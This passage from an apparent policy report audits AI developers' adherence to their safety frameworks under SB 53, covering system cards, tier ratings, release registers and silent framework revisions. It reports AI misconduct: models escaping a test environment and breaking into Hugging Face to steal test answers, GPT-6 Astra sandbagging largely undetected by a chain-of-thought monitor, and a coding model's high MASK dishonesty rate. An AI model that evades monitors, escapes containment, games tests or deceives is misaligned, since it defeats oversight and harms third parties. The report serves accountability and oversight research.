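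OpenAI sets out three tiers of increasing capability for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. In the cyber table, for instance, a Tier 1 model may help with known methods of attack, while a Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems by itself. OpenAI commits to estimating risks with these tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It has no tier table for harmful manipulation. It describes its approach to that risk as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. It also calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement.

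Other passages are firmer. OpenAI writes that "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. It also runs tests before deployment to indicate whether a model may have reached a new tier, and it uses the cyber tiers to make decisions. It is hard to see how OpenAI could do all this without forming a view on which tier each model is in, but it does not promise in the framework to publish that view as a tier.

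### The charge over the missing tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times since publishing the framework. Forlini reports that OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without assigning any of them a tier in any category. The Midas Project most emphasized loss of control, a category that OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework lacks. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the internet.

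OpenAI said it was confident in its compliance. It also described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and the Frontier Governance Framework as explaining how its practices align with particular laws. OpenAI had described the relationship in almost the same terms when it announced the Frontier Governance Framework in May, so this was not a new defence.

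OpenAI's framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation and does not tie particular safeguards to particular tiers. OpenAI promises only to tailor its safeguards to a model's capability and deployment, "as appropriate". Forlini describes a stricter commitment, to give each new model a tier in all four categories, with different safeguards for each tier. The accusation may still be right, but an auditor should code the framework's own words, not a journalist's or a campaigner's summary.

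The larger weakness in OpenAI's answer is that OpenAI itself named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, so the Act holds it to that document even if the Preparedness Framework matters more to its staff. OpenAI's better argument is that the two documents together describe its practices, so a rating under one can stand in for a tier under the other. Whether it can depends on how closely the two scales match.

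### What the cards contain

The ratings in the cards all come from the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the three models in the family High for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry, and below High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI gave the same ratings in the card for the June preview. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for self-improvement.

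The Astra card contains no tiers and does not mention the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI revised the card on 22 and 29 September, after the charge became public. The first revision added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, again with Preparedness ratings only. The framework also allows "other reporting", so an auditor has to check documents other than the card. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published on the day of Astra's release, repeats the Critical rating and has no tier either.

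In cybersecurity the two scales match almost exactly. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws across many hardened critical systems without human help, or carry out novel attacks from start to finish when given only a broad goal. Tier 3 has a nearly identical definition, so Astra is effectively a Tier 3 model, though it isn't called one. High and Tier 2 are also defined similarly, which would put the GPT-5.6 models in Tier 2.

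The match for biology and chemistry is just as close. Tier 2 repeats the High threshold's test of meaningful help to novices, including the 2021 baseline. The Preparedness ratings do not cover radiological or nuclear weapons, although the newer framework's category does. OpenAI explains there that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

Forlini also reports that the cards have no section corresponding to any of the four categories. This is overstated for Astra, whose card has long sections on cybersecurity and on biology and chemistry, including results from outside testers. Only the card's headings and rating scale belong to the other framework.

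Loss of control is different because a reader cannot work out the tier. A model reaches Tier 2 if it has broadly the same impact as a human expert doing complex, sustained work and can reliably evade detection under a variety of tests. This includes evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

The Astra card has plenty of evidence on both points. OpenAI instructed the model to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid being caught. A monitor that saw only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably.

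Other results are more reassuring. When OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system planted in a cybersecurity test, a monitor that could also see the model's actions caught it every time. Astra also could not hide the reasoning it needed for difficult mathematics from this kind of monitor. In a test of expert-level work, Astra scored 78 per cent on 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High.

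A careful reader could use these results to argue for either Tier 1 or Tier 2. OpenAI published the results without saying which tier applies, which is the judgment its tiers are meant to record. This omission is the strongest part of the Midas Project's case.

### One card under two readings

On a strong reading of the framework, OpenAI promised to assign every covered model a tier in each category and to publish that tier. On a weak reading, OpenAI may use tiers when it sees fit and keeps its promise by publishing substantial details of its assessments in any form. The codes for Astra under these readings are as follows.

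| Category | What the Astra card contains | Strong reading | Weak reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | A rating equivalent to Tier 3 | Partly reported | Reported |
| CBRN | A rating equivalent to Tier 2, for biology and chemistry | Partly reported | Reported |
| Loss of control | Many test results, no overall level | Absent | Reported |
| Harmful manipulation | No section | Absent | Not applicable |

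On the strong reading, all four commitments apply, so one auditor would give the card a strict rate of 0 per cent and a lenient rate of 50 per cent. On the weak reading, three apply and OpenAI has kept them all, so the other auditor would give the same card 100 per cent on both rates.

Neither reading fits the framework well. Under the strong reading, OpenAI would need to report a tier for harmful manipulation, even though it never defined tiers for that risk. The weak reading makes the tiers pointless for anyone outside the company, although the framework is meant to show the public and regulators how OpenAI assesses risk. The qualifier "where appropriate and practicable" is also a poor excuse in cybersecurity, because OpenAI was able to rate Astra on an almost identical scale.

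On the most natural reading, OpenAI owed readers a conclusion in each of the three categories with tiers. Astra's card then gets "partly reported" for all three, because it has equivalent ratings for cyber offence and for biology and chemistry, and evidence without a rating for loss of control. The strict rate is 0 per cent and the lenient rate 100 per cent, so a reader would learn far more from the passages themselves than from a percentage based on three commitments.

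The choice of framework matters even more than the choice of reading. The Astra card does well against the disclosure promise in section 5.2 of the Preparedness Framework. It describes the testing, gives evaluations in all three tracked categories and describes the safeguards at length, though it covers OpenAI's reasons for releasing the model more briefly. An auditor who accepted OpenAI's view of which document is the foundation would report close to full adherence.

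How an auditor splits commitments could also affect a fine. The Midas Project counts at least three violations, one for each release. If a court accepted the strong reading and treated each missing tier as a separate violation, there would be twelve, four for each release, and the maximum penalty would rise from $3 million to $12 million. OpenAI could have avoided this argument by including a table in each card that listed the four categories, with a tier for each or a reason for not assigning one.

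### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed trigger

The earlier dispute concerned a duty to apply safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, before the Frontier Governance Framework existed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach High for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, that framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

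OpenAI answered that the safeguards are necessary only when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said it had clarified its intention in GPT-5.3-Codex's system card with the phrase "in conjunction with". It also argued, based on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, that the model lacked such autonomy.

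OpenAI and The Midas Project agree on which safeguards are at issue, so the coding scheme classifies their disagreement as one over the trigger. The Midas Project has a second objection, which applies even if OpenAI is right about the wording.

| Reading | Trigger | Was it met? | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critics' | High cyber rating | Yes, by OpenAI's own rating | Absent |
| OpenAI's | High cyber rating and long-range autonomy | No, by OpenAI's proxy tests | Not applicable |
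| OpenAI's, with the critics' doubts about the tests | High cyber rating and long-range autonomy | Unknown | Unresolved |

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, rejected OpenAI's claim of ambiguity. He had read the documents and found the requirement clear. To him, OpenAI seemed to be blaming the wording to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor changed it before the release.

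The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because an older, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI has said that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. That makes its reading convenient, because if the duty depends on an ability that nobody can measure properly, the company largely decides for itself whether the duty applies.

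The group also argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. This is the group's most useful argument for an auditor. If a developer can use the system card, the document being tested, to explain what its framework meant, it can fit the promise to whatever it did. An auditor should therefore code the framework as it stood before the release and record the developer's later explanation beside it.

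Contract law handles a similar problem by letting courts read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. It is an open question whether a court would treat a framework under SB 53 the same way. In OpenAI's favour, it published its interpretation with the model, where critics could find and attack it. Critics would have had more trouble catching a company that left out the safeguards without saying so.

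A reporting rate covers only duties to report, so it would miss this dispute, which is about a duty to install safeguards. Counting the dispute as another failure in the invented example would hardly help, since the strict rate would fall only from 50 to 48 per cent. An auditor should list disputed safeguards by name next to the rate, with both readings of the trigger.

OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework attaches no particular safeguards to its tiers, so the same dispute could hardly arise under it. A critic could complain that the safeguards were not "appropriate", but that is much harder to prove than that they were missing.

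### No ruling yet

When Nolan asked the California Attorney General's office about GPT-5.3-Codex, a representative said the office was committed to enforcing the state's AI transparency and safety laws. The office would not confirm or deny an investigation. No regulator has published a finding on either dispute, and the Attorney General's November lawsuit against OpenAI concerned other conduct.

The silence may be partly because the system is new. In the Carnegie report published that month, Ziosi and the other contributors treat California as still beginning to implement its law. They describe the law's approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own risk management and government bodies check their claims. So far, a small non-profit and a few journalists have done most of the public checking.

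A ruling on Astra would give auditors an official view of how much freedom a phrase like "where appropriate and practicable" leaves a developer. A ruling on GPT-5.3-Codex would settle whether a company can explain an unclear promise after the fact. Until then, an auditor who finds an ambiguous commitment should publish the rate under each reading and say which reading the wording better supports.

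## Which models must be reported on, and by when

OpenAI's critics could quote a system card in both of those disputes. But if a developer releases a model without a card, an auditor who starts by collecting cards will miss it, and the omission may even raise the developer's average. The auditor therefore needs a list of every released model, compiled without regard to which ones have cards.

### How trial researchers made their list

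Researchers studying unreported clinical trials faced the same problem. In the United States, the FDA Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors of certain trials to post results on the public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of the primary completion date, which is the day the last participant is last checked for the main outcome. In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (Lancet, 2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre started with the whole register and removed every trial whose results were not yet due.

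| Step | Trials |
|---|---|
| On the register on 16 September 2019 | 316,342 |
| Removed: outside the reporting rule | 294,817 |
| Removed: results not yet due | 16,650 |
| Removed: sponsor held an official certificate of delay | 666 |
| Due to report | 4,209 |
| Reported within the year | 1,722 (40.9%) |
| Reported late | 964 (22.9%) |
| Not reported | 1,523 (36.2%) |

Sponsors had therefore reported 63.8 per cent of the due trials at some point. If the team had started from the posted results, it would have missed the 1,523 unreported trials. It would have found that 64 per cent of the remaining 2,686 were reported on time, 23 percentage points higher than the rate for all due trials.

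When the register was unclear, the team gave the sponsor the benefit of the doubt. It excluded trials if missing or inconsistent data made it impossible to tell whether they were due to report. If a completion date had no day, the team assumed the last day of the month. These rules probably missed some real breaches, but they made it hard for sponsors to claim they had been falsely accused.

The team could do this because regulators had defined which trials the law covered in terms that matched fields on the register, which took them a decade. Earlier researchers had to guess, and DeVito and colleagues found that two earlier studies had included trials the law did not cover.

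The choice of rule can greatly change how many reports count as missing. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* used the World Health Organization's best practice as its standard and found 1,468 overdue trials without results on the register in October 2020. It counted only four of these as covered by American law, but the true number was probably higher because a court ruling that year had extended the law to older trials. An auditor of AI companies also has to state whether a missing system card breaks a law, a framework, another public pledge or only good practice.

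### Listing the releases

An auditor can reasonably start with the twelve companies that METR identifies as having published frameworks, plus any other developer that a state law covers. For each company, the auditor searches release announcements, technical documentation, cloud providers' catalogues and independent leaderboards to list every model, version or mode that people outside the company could use during the chosen period.

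Each mode needs its own entry because the same model can behave differently across modes. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalogue page for an xAI model, gives a dishonesty rate of 0.47 on MASK when the model reasons before answering and 0.63 when it does not. xAI's limit at the time was 0.5, so the model met it only when reasoning.

For each release, the auditor records the date when outsiders could first use it, the framework version in force that day and the wording that determines whether the framework applied. This wording varies between developers. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, promises a risk assessment for the first external deployment of a new frontier model and another for later versions with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". xAI (2026) says it "may" run a smaller evaluation at certain points, including the release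 of an updated model. An update that requires a risk assessment from Google could therefore require nothing from xAI until its yearly assessment.

The auditor can then give each release one of five codes.

| Code | When it applies |
|---|---|
| On time | A card covering the model was public by the day outsiders could first use it |
| Late | The card appeared afterwards; record the number of days |
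| Borrowed | The model has no card of its own, and the developer relies on its evaluations of an earlier model |
| Missing | There is no card, and the developer has not pointed to another model's evaluations |
| Not due | No rule the auditor is applying requires a card; record why |

Suppose a developer makes twelve releases in a year, and cards are not due for two of them. Of the other ten, five have cards on time, two have late cards, one relies on another model's card and two have nothing. The on-time rate is 50 per cent, and the share with a card of their own by the audit date is 70 per cent. Suppose each release carries ten reporting commitments and each of the seven cards fulfils six. An audit of the cards alone gives an adherence rate of 60 per cent. To measure how much the company told the public about its models, the auditor would count all ten releases. If the auditor finds nothing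 published for the other three, the rate is 42 per cent.

All these figures depend on the audit date, because a missing card becomes a late one once the company publishes it. DeVito and colleagues downloaded the register at least fifteen times a month but took their main results from a single day's copy. An auditor of system cards should also fix a date, and avoid comparing a company that released its models last week with one that has had a year to publish cards for its models.

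### Gemini 2.5 Pro: a late card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the model still had no card on 9 April. Google DeepMind had told them a week earlier that it had tested the model before release and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". An auditor would have coded the card as "missing" on 9 April, but the final code is "late" because Google published the card later that spring. Reed and colleagues scored that card against STREAM.

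It is harder to say which deadline Google missed. Google DeepMind dates version 2.0 of its framework to 4 February 2025, so that version was in force. But Nolan and Kahn accused the company of breaking promises it had made elsewhere. At the White House in 2023, Google had agreed to publish reports for all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. It had made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct and at Seoul. The passages Nolan and Kahn quote describe what a report should contain but don't set a date.

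Google's next framework, version 3.0, would not have settled the matter either. Its disclosure section covers telling governments when a model has reached a threshold and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, but does not promise to publish a card. An auditor who checked only that section would code Gemini 2.5 Pro's card as not due, which is formally right but overlooks the White House pledge. It would be better to code the release against each promise separately and give the delay in days.

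Other developers also released models before publishing their safety reports that year. Nolan and Kahn note that OpenAI published its card for deep research weeks after releasing the product. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, and did not answer when Fortune (2025) asked whether one existed. The Grok 4 card is dated 20 August, according to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, more than a month after the model's release.

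These delays all came before SB 53 took effect and made the day of release a legal deadline, which the earlier pledges lacked.

### Gemini 3 Deep Think: a borrowed evaluation

On 12 February 2026, Google released a new version of Deep Think, its mode for difficult scientific problems, without a card. Google's announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, called the release a "major upgrade". The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

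When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied, Gallagher recounts. The spokesperson later added that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and found the model safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a review of the release, reports that Deep Think was in fact a way of running this newer model. According to the review, Google corrected its position to say that the upgrade did not trigger the framework's requirements, but that the company had done extra testing and would share it soon.

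Borrowing an earlier assessment can be reasonable. Google's framework allows the company to skip steps "where a previous risk assessment is still appropriate", and repeating every test after a small update would waste time. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) had also described Deep Think as an optional setting of that model, so it was natural to treat the two as one. But Google had published a separate *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) for the previous generation's version. AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* reported that Google had also held back the first Gemini 3 Deep Think for safety testing.

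The benchmark scores weaken Google's first reply. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 without Deep Think. The new underlying model therefore accounts for 46 of the 53.5 points separating the new Deep Think from Gemini 3 Pro, and Deep Think itself for only 7.5. Google was relying on tests of a model that lacked most of the improvement. The framework's trigger is a "material increase in performance", and this gain seems clearly to meet it, although one reasoning benchmark cannot establish that a model is more dangerous.

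Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, defended Google on different grounds while people still thought that Deep Think ran on the old model. He argued that a model's abilities depend on how much computing power it uses to answer, and that the release made little difference to safety because anyone willing to spend enough could already get more out of Gemini 3 Pro than Deep Think did. He thinks developers should test what a model can do with, say, $1,000 of computing per question. The review replies that if outsiders could already build an equivalent of Deep Think, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro at that level of computing when it launched, and if they could not, Deep Think needed its own tests. Either way, Google should have published a result at that level.

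For the week from 12 February, Deep Think should be coded "borrowed", with a note that Google had misidentified the underlying model. The safety reports that followed covered Deep Think and, according to the review, found it no more dangerous than Gemini 3.1 Pro after allowing for its extra cost. An auditor who accepts those reports as Deep Think's card would change the code to "late", by about seven days. The promise to run a new risk assessment has a separate entry, coded "reported as done" because Google said it had done additional testing, though Google denied that the framework required it.

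Reusing an earlier model's evaluation for a new model should count as a success only if the developer names the earlier model at release, explains why its results still apply, and correctly identifies the model it is selling. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a later version of the company's framework, sets out more clearly when the company reassesses new versions of its models, which should make similar disputes easier to settle in future.

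### Grok Code Fast 1: a limit without an exception

xAI's coding model had a card, and the card contained the damaging number. This dispute is about whether the framework's limit applied to that type of model.

xAI (2025) stated its condition for deploying a system as a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". The benchmark asks a model the same thing neutrally and under pressure. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant for a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model says yes there and no when asked plainly, it has lied. The framework has no exception for coding models or for any other kind.

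xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days later, gives the rate of 71.9 per cent without mentioning the limit. Instead of claiming an exemption for coding models, xAI argues in the card that the result does not "pose serious concerns" because it does not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. That is an argument about how much the breach matters, and it leaves open whether there was one. xAI also acknowledges in the card that the model can serve as a general-purpose chat model, and gives this as its reason for running most of the tests it had run on Grok 4.

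xAI had a better defence in its framework. The closing section allows that, for a particular "type of release", the expected benefits of deployment may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. xAI could have cited this passage and explained what the benefits were. It did neither, and if the passage excuses any release that the company considers worthwhile, the limit means very little.

AI Lab Watch points out that the limit, as written, does not depend on a model's abilities or its use. The Midas Project adds that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when the model acts by itself, as coding models do. xAI ran MASK on the model without the software that lets it use tools, so the score does not show how honest the model was in its main job.

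xAI reported on time and disclosed the result. Its commitment to withhold a model above the limit is coded "contradicted", because its own card shows that it deployed one. An auditor can record that breach without claiming that it made the public less safe. According to AI Lab Watch, MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and a limit of 50 per cent would be far too high even if it did. On that view, xAI failed to follow its framework, and the rule it broke was also a bad one.

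An auditor who accepts a scope argument may also remove a model from the list. If coding models had been accepted as exempt in advance, the auditor would have left Grok Code Fast 1 out of the denominator and nobody would have compared 71.9 with 50. Auditors should therefore accept only exemptions that were in the framework's text before release, and should list every model they exclude, as DeVito's team did for trials with certificates of delay.

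### The models behind the Hugging Face intrusion

A list of releases omits models that the developer never released. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models were responsible. The models had escaped from a test environment and were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a system card and a High rating. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion mainly to a "highly capable, internal-only research model", which had no card when it broke in.

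Several outsiders thought this model had already reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI later gave Astra that rating. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a model at that level until it had specified suitable safeguards. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode said the model looked "awfully like" it met the definition. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project agreed, based on a plain reading of the definition.

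Johnston also noted that OpenAI might disagree, because the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the models may not have used the most severe ones, which give an attacker deep control of an operating system. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review.

In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that monitoring had not been running on the model that escaped because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* called Astra the first model the company was designating as Critical. OpenAI had evidently not given the research model that rating, but this does not show whether the model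 deserved it.

No system card was due for the research model, because OpenAI's promise to publish test results covers major deployments and SB 53 requires a transparency report when a model is released. Europe's rules may not cover a model that stays inside the company either (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). The promise to halt development, however, applies before any release. An auditor should code that promise as unresolved, since OpenAI has published neither a rating for the model nor a reason why the definition did not fit.

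Unreleased models are the most serious gap in any list made from public sources. The frameworks' strictest duties begin during development, but developers usually don't have to tell the public about a model until they release it. Outsiders learned about one such model only because it attacked another company.

### What a register of AI models would need

A register could close much of this gap if developers had to enter each model before using or releasing it. The disputed cases suggest what each entry should contain.

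| Field | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| An identifier for each version and mode | One mode can be inside a limit and another outside it, as with Grok 4 Fast |
| The underlying model | Google first named the wrong one for Deep Think |
| Dates of first internal use, first outside access and general release | Different duties start at different stages |
| Framework version and the developer's view of which commitments apply | xAI would have had to claim an exemption before anyone saw the score |
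| Dated copies of every card | Cards change after publication |
| The reason for any delay or missing card | An approved delay is different from silence |

Dated copies of system cards are needed because developers can change a card without saying so. AI Lab Watch noticed that xAI removed a reference to testing by the UK's AI Security Institute from the Grok 4 card a day or two after publishing it. xAI did not announce the change, and the card still showed its original date.

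Someone must also be responsible for the entries. US law makes a trial's sponsor responsible for its data on ClinicalTrials.gov and treats what the sponsor entered as binding, even if it is out of date. Under the same rule, a developer could not escape a deadline by recording the wrong release date. Reliable dates would also allow penalties to increase with the length of the delay. The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day, whereas SB 53 sets a maximum penalty for each violation.

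Experience with clinical trials suggests that a register of AI models may be incomplete. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Investigators had registered only 64 per cent in advance. They had posted results on the register for 46 per cent but published journal articles for 69 per cent, so the measured reporting rate depended heavily on which source was checked. An AI register should therefore link to results wherever the developer published them, and auditors should keep checking the register against announcements and catalogues.

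Developers would object most to listing unreleased models, since an entry could reveal their plans to competitors. ClinicalTrials.gov similarly does not disclose whether a trial belongs to an application for a new drug, and DeVito's team left out any trial whose status depended on that fact. For AI, a regulator could keep the entries for internal models confidential and publish only how many there were and how many had a completed risk assessment. California's Office of Emergency Services would be an obvious choice to hold the entries, since it already receives assessments of risk from internal use.

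Record-keeping should not be a great burden. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment, so the company already has to know which stage a model has reached. The public record would also be small. ClinicalTrials.gov had more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, while the releases of a dozen AI developers would fit in a spreadsheet. A watchdog could start that spreadsheet without permission, but only a regulator could require developers to report models they never release.

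## How revisions change the standard being applied

Developers keep revising their safety frameworks, so an auditor has to decide which version to check each release against. A system card can meet every requirement in the current framework and still fall short of the version in force when the developer tested the model.

In October 2024, after a year under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the policy's three-month interval ended (Anthropic, 2026). The new version it published that month extended the interval to six months, to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. Under the new interval, the same evaluations would have been almost three months early.

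A revision to a framework can hide a serious breach. Grok Code Fast 1, xAI's coding model, exceeded the dishonesty limit in the company's August 2025 framework. In June 2026 xAI replaced that limit with a general statement about judging whether risks are acceptable. Anyone who checks the model's old card against the June framework will miss the breach, because the new framework has no numerical limit on dishonesty.

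### How many changes developers announce

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how much of this rewriting the developers themselves disclosed. Zhu collected the public versions of all twelve developers' frameworks and anything the developers had published about their revisions. Five developers had published only one version. For the other seven, Zhu traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions.

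A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who had to act, how strongly the wording bound them, how much they had to disclose, or what had to happen after a result. Replacing "will" with "may" was therefore material, unlike rewording a sentence without making it weaker or stronger.

Zhu then read the developer's account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. A change was "announced" if a reader of that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was "partly announced" if the account mentioned the commitment, or the group it belonged to, but not how it had changed. It was "silent" if the account did not refer to it. Microsoft, for example, wrote that it was "adjusting the update cadence" of its framework. Zhu coded this as partly announced because a reader could not tell that Microsoft had moved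 its review from every six months to at least every twelve.

Let M be the number of material changes, P the number partly announced and S the number silent. Then

strict silent revision rate = (S + P) ÷ M

lenient silent revision rate = S ÷ M.

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so it has no rate. The other eight pairs contain 392 material changes, of which the developers announced 140, partly announced 134 and left 118 silent. The strict rate is 252/392, or 64 per cent, and the lenient rate is 118/392, or 30 per cent.

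| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share of changed commitments that became weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
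| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

Across all twelve pairs, 75 per cent of the changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, and excluding those 54 cases lowers the share to 70 per cent. The 306 changes also leave out 173 commitments that developers added. Including them lowers the share to about 48 per cent of all material changes.

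On the strict measure, developers were silent about 70 per cent of weakenings and 52 per cent of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures are 33 and 30 per cent. Developers mentioned weakenings about as often as strengthenings, but were less likely to make the direction of the change clear. Google DeepMind, for instance, had defined one threshold as AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. It replaced this with acceleration from "historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. In seven of the eight pairs, the strict measure shows more silence about weakenings than about strengthenings. However, the comparison rests on only 54 strengthenings, and some revisions had just two or four of them.

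Changes to promises about what a developer will disclose are the most relevant to an adherence audit. On the strict measure, 69 per cent of these changes were silent, compared with 29 per cent on the lenient one.

### What a redline adds

Longer explanations did not clearly cover more of the changes. On the strict measure, Anthropic's account of RSP 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and left out 67 per cent of the changes, while Google DeepMind's 358-word list for its version 3.1 left out 48 per cent. Itemised changelogs left out 61 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for narrative announcements, but with only eight pairs Zhu could not distinguish this difference from chance.

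A redline is a copy of the new text with every insertion and deletion marked, so its silent rate is zero by construction. Zhu checked this on one revision, from RSP 3.0 to 3.1, and the redline showed all five material changes. On the strict measure, two of the five were silent in Anthropic's written summaries of the same revision. But a redline doesn't separate important edits from trivial ones. This one had 15 marked passages, six of them purely editorial. Anthropic also never stated the direction of two of the material changes.

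Language models did much of the study's coding and all the reliability checks, and they agreed least on whether a developer had announced a change. When Zhu re-examined the disputed codes, the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 per cent, but the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30, so the lenient rate depends heavily on how generously one reads a vague line in a changelog. Counting sections of the framework instead of single commitments also lowers the strict rate to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20. Zhu has no comparable figures for other regulated standards and draws no conclusion about motive.

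Because the study also excludes system cards, it shows how much the standard changed and how much of that change developers explained, but not how many cards would score differently as a result.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

The revision with the most material changes in Zhu's study took effect on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced RSP 2.2 with a complete rewrite. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its more ambitious recommendations for the industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its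 competitors.

Version 3.0 also changed where readers should look for information. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its released models and some internal ones. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it does not treat as hard commitments.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, the capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, describes its own highest security standard as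 "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason, which Gallagher quotes. He said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force a costly slowdown. He does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. But if he is right about the pressure, a strict framework can make the system card less reliable, because the company that might have to slow down also judges whether its model has reached the threshold.

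Gallagher objects that current law does not stop a company from weakening its commitments when they become inconvenient. GovAI views the update more favourably in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but worries that other developers will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own.

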